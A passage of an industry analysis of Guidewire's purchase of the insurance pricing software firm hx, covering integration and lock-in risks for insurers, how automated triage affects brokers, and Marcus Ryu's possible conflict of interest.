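Duck Creek lists hx as a partner, so some insurers may set prices in hx and keep their policies in Duck Creek. Their pricing software will soon belong to Guidewire, Duck Creek's main rival. Guidewire doesn't appear to have said publicly how long it will support connections between hx and Duck Creek, or on what terms.

Guidewire has good reasons not to cut these customers off. They provide some of the revenue it is paying for, and hx's former shareholders may need that revenue to earn the $400m. An insurer that lost its pricing software this way would also be unlikely to buy its next core system from Guidewire.

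Hx's connections to Duck Creek are more likely to be neglected than suddenly ended. Guidewire's engineers might release the link between claims and predictions for ClaimCenter first and for Duck Creek two years later, or never. Duck Creek might also become less willing to tell hx about planned changes to its software. The connections would still work, but the insurer's IT staff would have to do more to maintain them.

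Guidewire could also discount hx for insurers that buy InsuranceSuite. Suppose an insurer pays $1.3m a year for hx and Guidewire offers to cut that to $800,000. The $500,000 saving won't pay for a new core system, but it could matter to an insurer that already plans to replace one.

Other hx partners face a similar problem. Send's workbench gets prices from hx, so Send will now depend on Guidewire, which sells its own underwriting software, UnderwritingCenter. Akur8 supplies rating factors to hx's customers, and Guidewire's PricingCenter does some of the same things as Akur8's software. Insurers that chose hx because it worked with other products they liked have reason to ask whether it still will.

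Customers own their pricing models, which gives them some protection. But a model written for hx uses hx's schema, screens and components, so it won't run elsewhere without changes. Aviva took nine months to move 20 models onto hx, and moving them off could take about as long, though coding agents should help. An insurer facing that move might accept a 10% price rise ($130,000 on a $1.3m contract) because leaving would cost more.

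An insurer therefore has reason to negotiate before its next renewal. It could ask for a limit on price rises, a minimum period of support for its core system, and the right to export every quote with its inputs and model version. It should also ask who at Guidewire can see its data, and will want the answer in its contract even though Guidewire has little obvious use for one insurer's hotel rates.

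### What changes for brokers?

Snape (2026) points out in *Faster quotes, faster declines?* that the deal could change what happens to a broker's submission before an underwriter sees it. Guidewire could offer hx's triage and pricing tools to many more insurers.

A fast refusal can help a broker. If the hotel group's cover expires in 30 days and an insurer takes ten days to say no, the broker has only 20 days left to find another insurer. A refusal within an hour would leave nearly all 30. At present, some submissions get no answer because nobody has time to read them.

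A fast refusal can be based on a mistake, such as reading £40m of hotels as £400m, and the broker may wrongly assume that the insurer has stopped covering hotels. The insurer could avoid this by including the reason from hx's triage log with the refusal. A broker who sees "insured value above £300m" can quickly correct the figure.

Insurers using the same software could also make the same mistakes. Suppose a broker approaches five insurers, each with a 5% chance of wrongly refusing the hotel group because of a misread file. The chance that all five refuse is about one in 3 million if their mistakes are unrelated, but 5% if they all use the same software and it misreads the file in the same way each time. Most of hx's named customers are specialist firms in the London market, so a London broker could face this problem before Guidewire sells hx to anyone else. Human review of surprising refusals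 would reduce the risk.

Brokers will probably adapt their submissions to the software. Some changes, such as clear column headings and a stated total insured value, would also help the insurer's staff. But a broker who learns that any hotel without sprinklers is automatically refused has a reason to be vague about sprinklers. The duty to disclose material facts still applies, but it is easier to enforce when an underwriter asks an awkward question.

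Guidewire has responded to worries about automation by saying that AI agents will work alongside underwriters, Insurance Journal reported. Santhirasenan, hx's chief executive, said in the announcement that underwriting judgement is "the highest-leverage work insurers do". But an insurer can let hyperoperator quote simple renewals by itself, so a person may not read every submission. A broker who wants to know whether a person will read the hotel group's file has to ask the insurer.

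### Marcus Ryu's connections to both companies

Marcus Ryu, Guidewire's co-founder and former chief executive, joined hx's board as a partner at Battery Ventures, which led the January 2024 funding round. Guidewire agreed to buy hx less than three years later.

It isn't clear which of these positions Ryu held in October 2026, or whether he took part in the negotiations. Insurance Journal, EconoTimes and secwatch.observer don't mention him in their accounts of the deal.

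Battery stood to gain from a high price. Its stake isn't public, but each 10% of hx's shares would bring roughly $170m at the base price, before adjustments. If Ryu shares in Battery's profits, as venture partners usually do, he gains too. Any Guidewire shares he still owns would give him some interest in a lower price.

The conflict would be serious if Ryu was also a Guidewire director when its board approved the purchase. Such a director would normally leave the negotiation and the vote to the other directors. US rules require a listed company to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which one of its directors has a material interest. The rule doesn't cover a founder who has left the board and owns few shares. Guidewire's next proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before its annual meeting, should list its directors and any such transaction.

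Ryu's history could also have helped the deal for ordinary reasons. He had run a core-system company and then sat on hx's board, so he was unusually well placed to see how the two products might work together, and he would have known whom to call at Guidewire.
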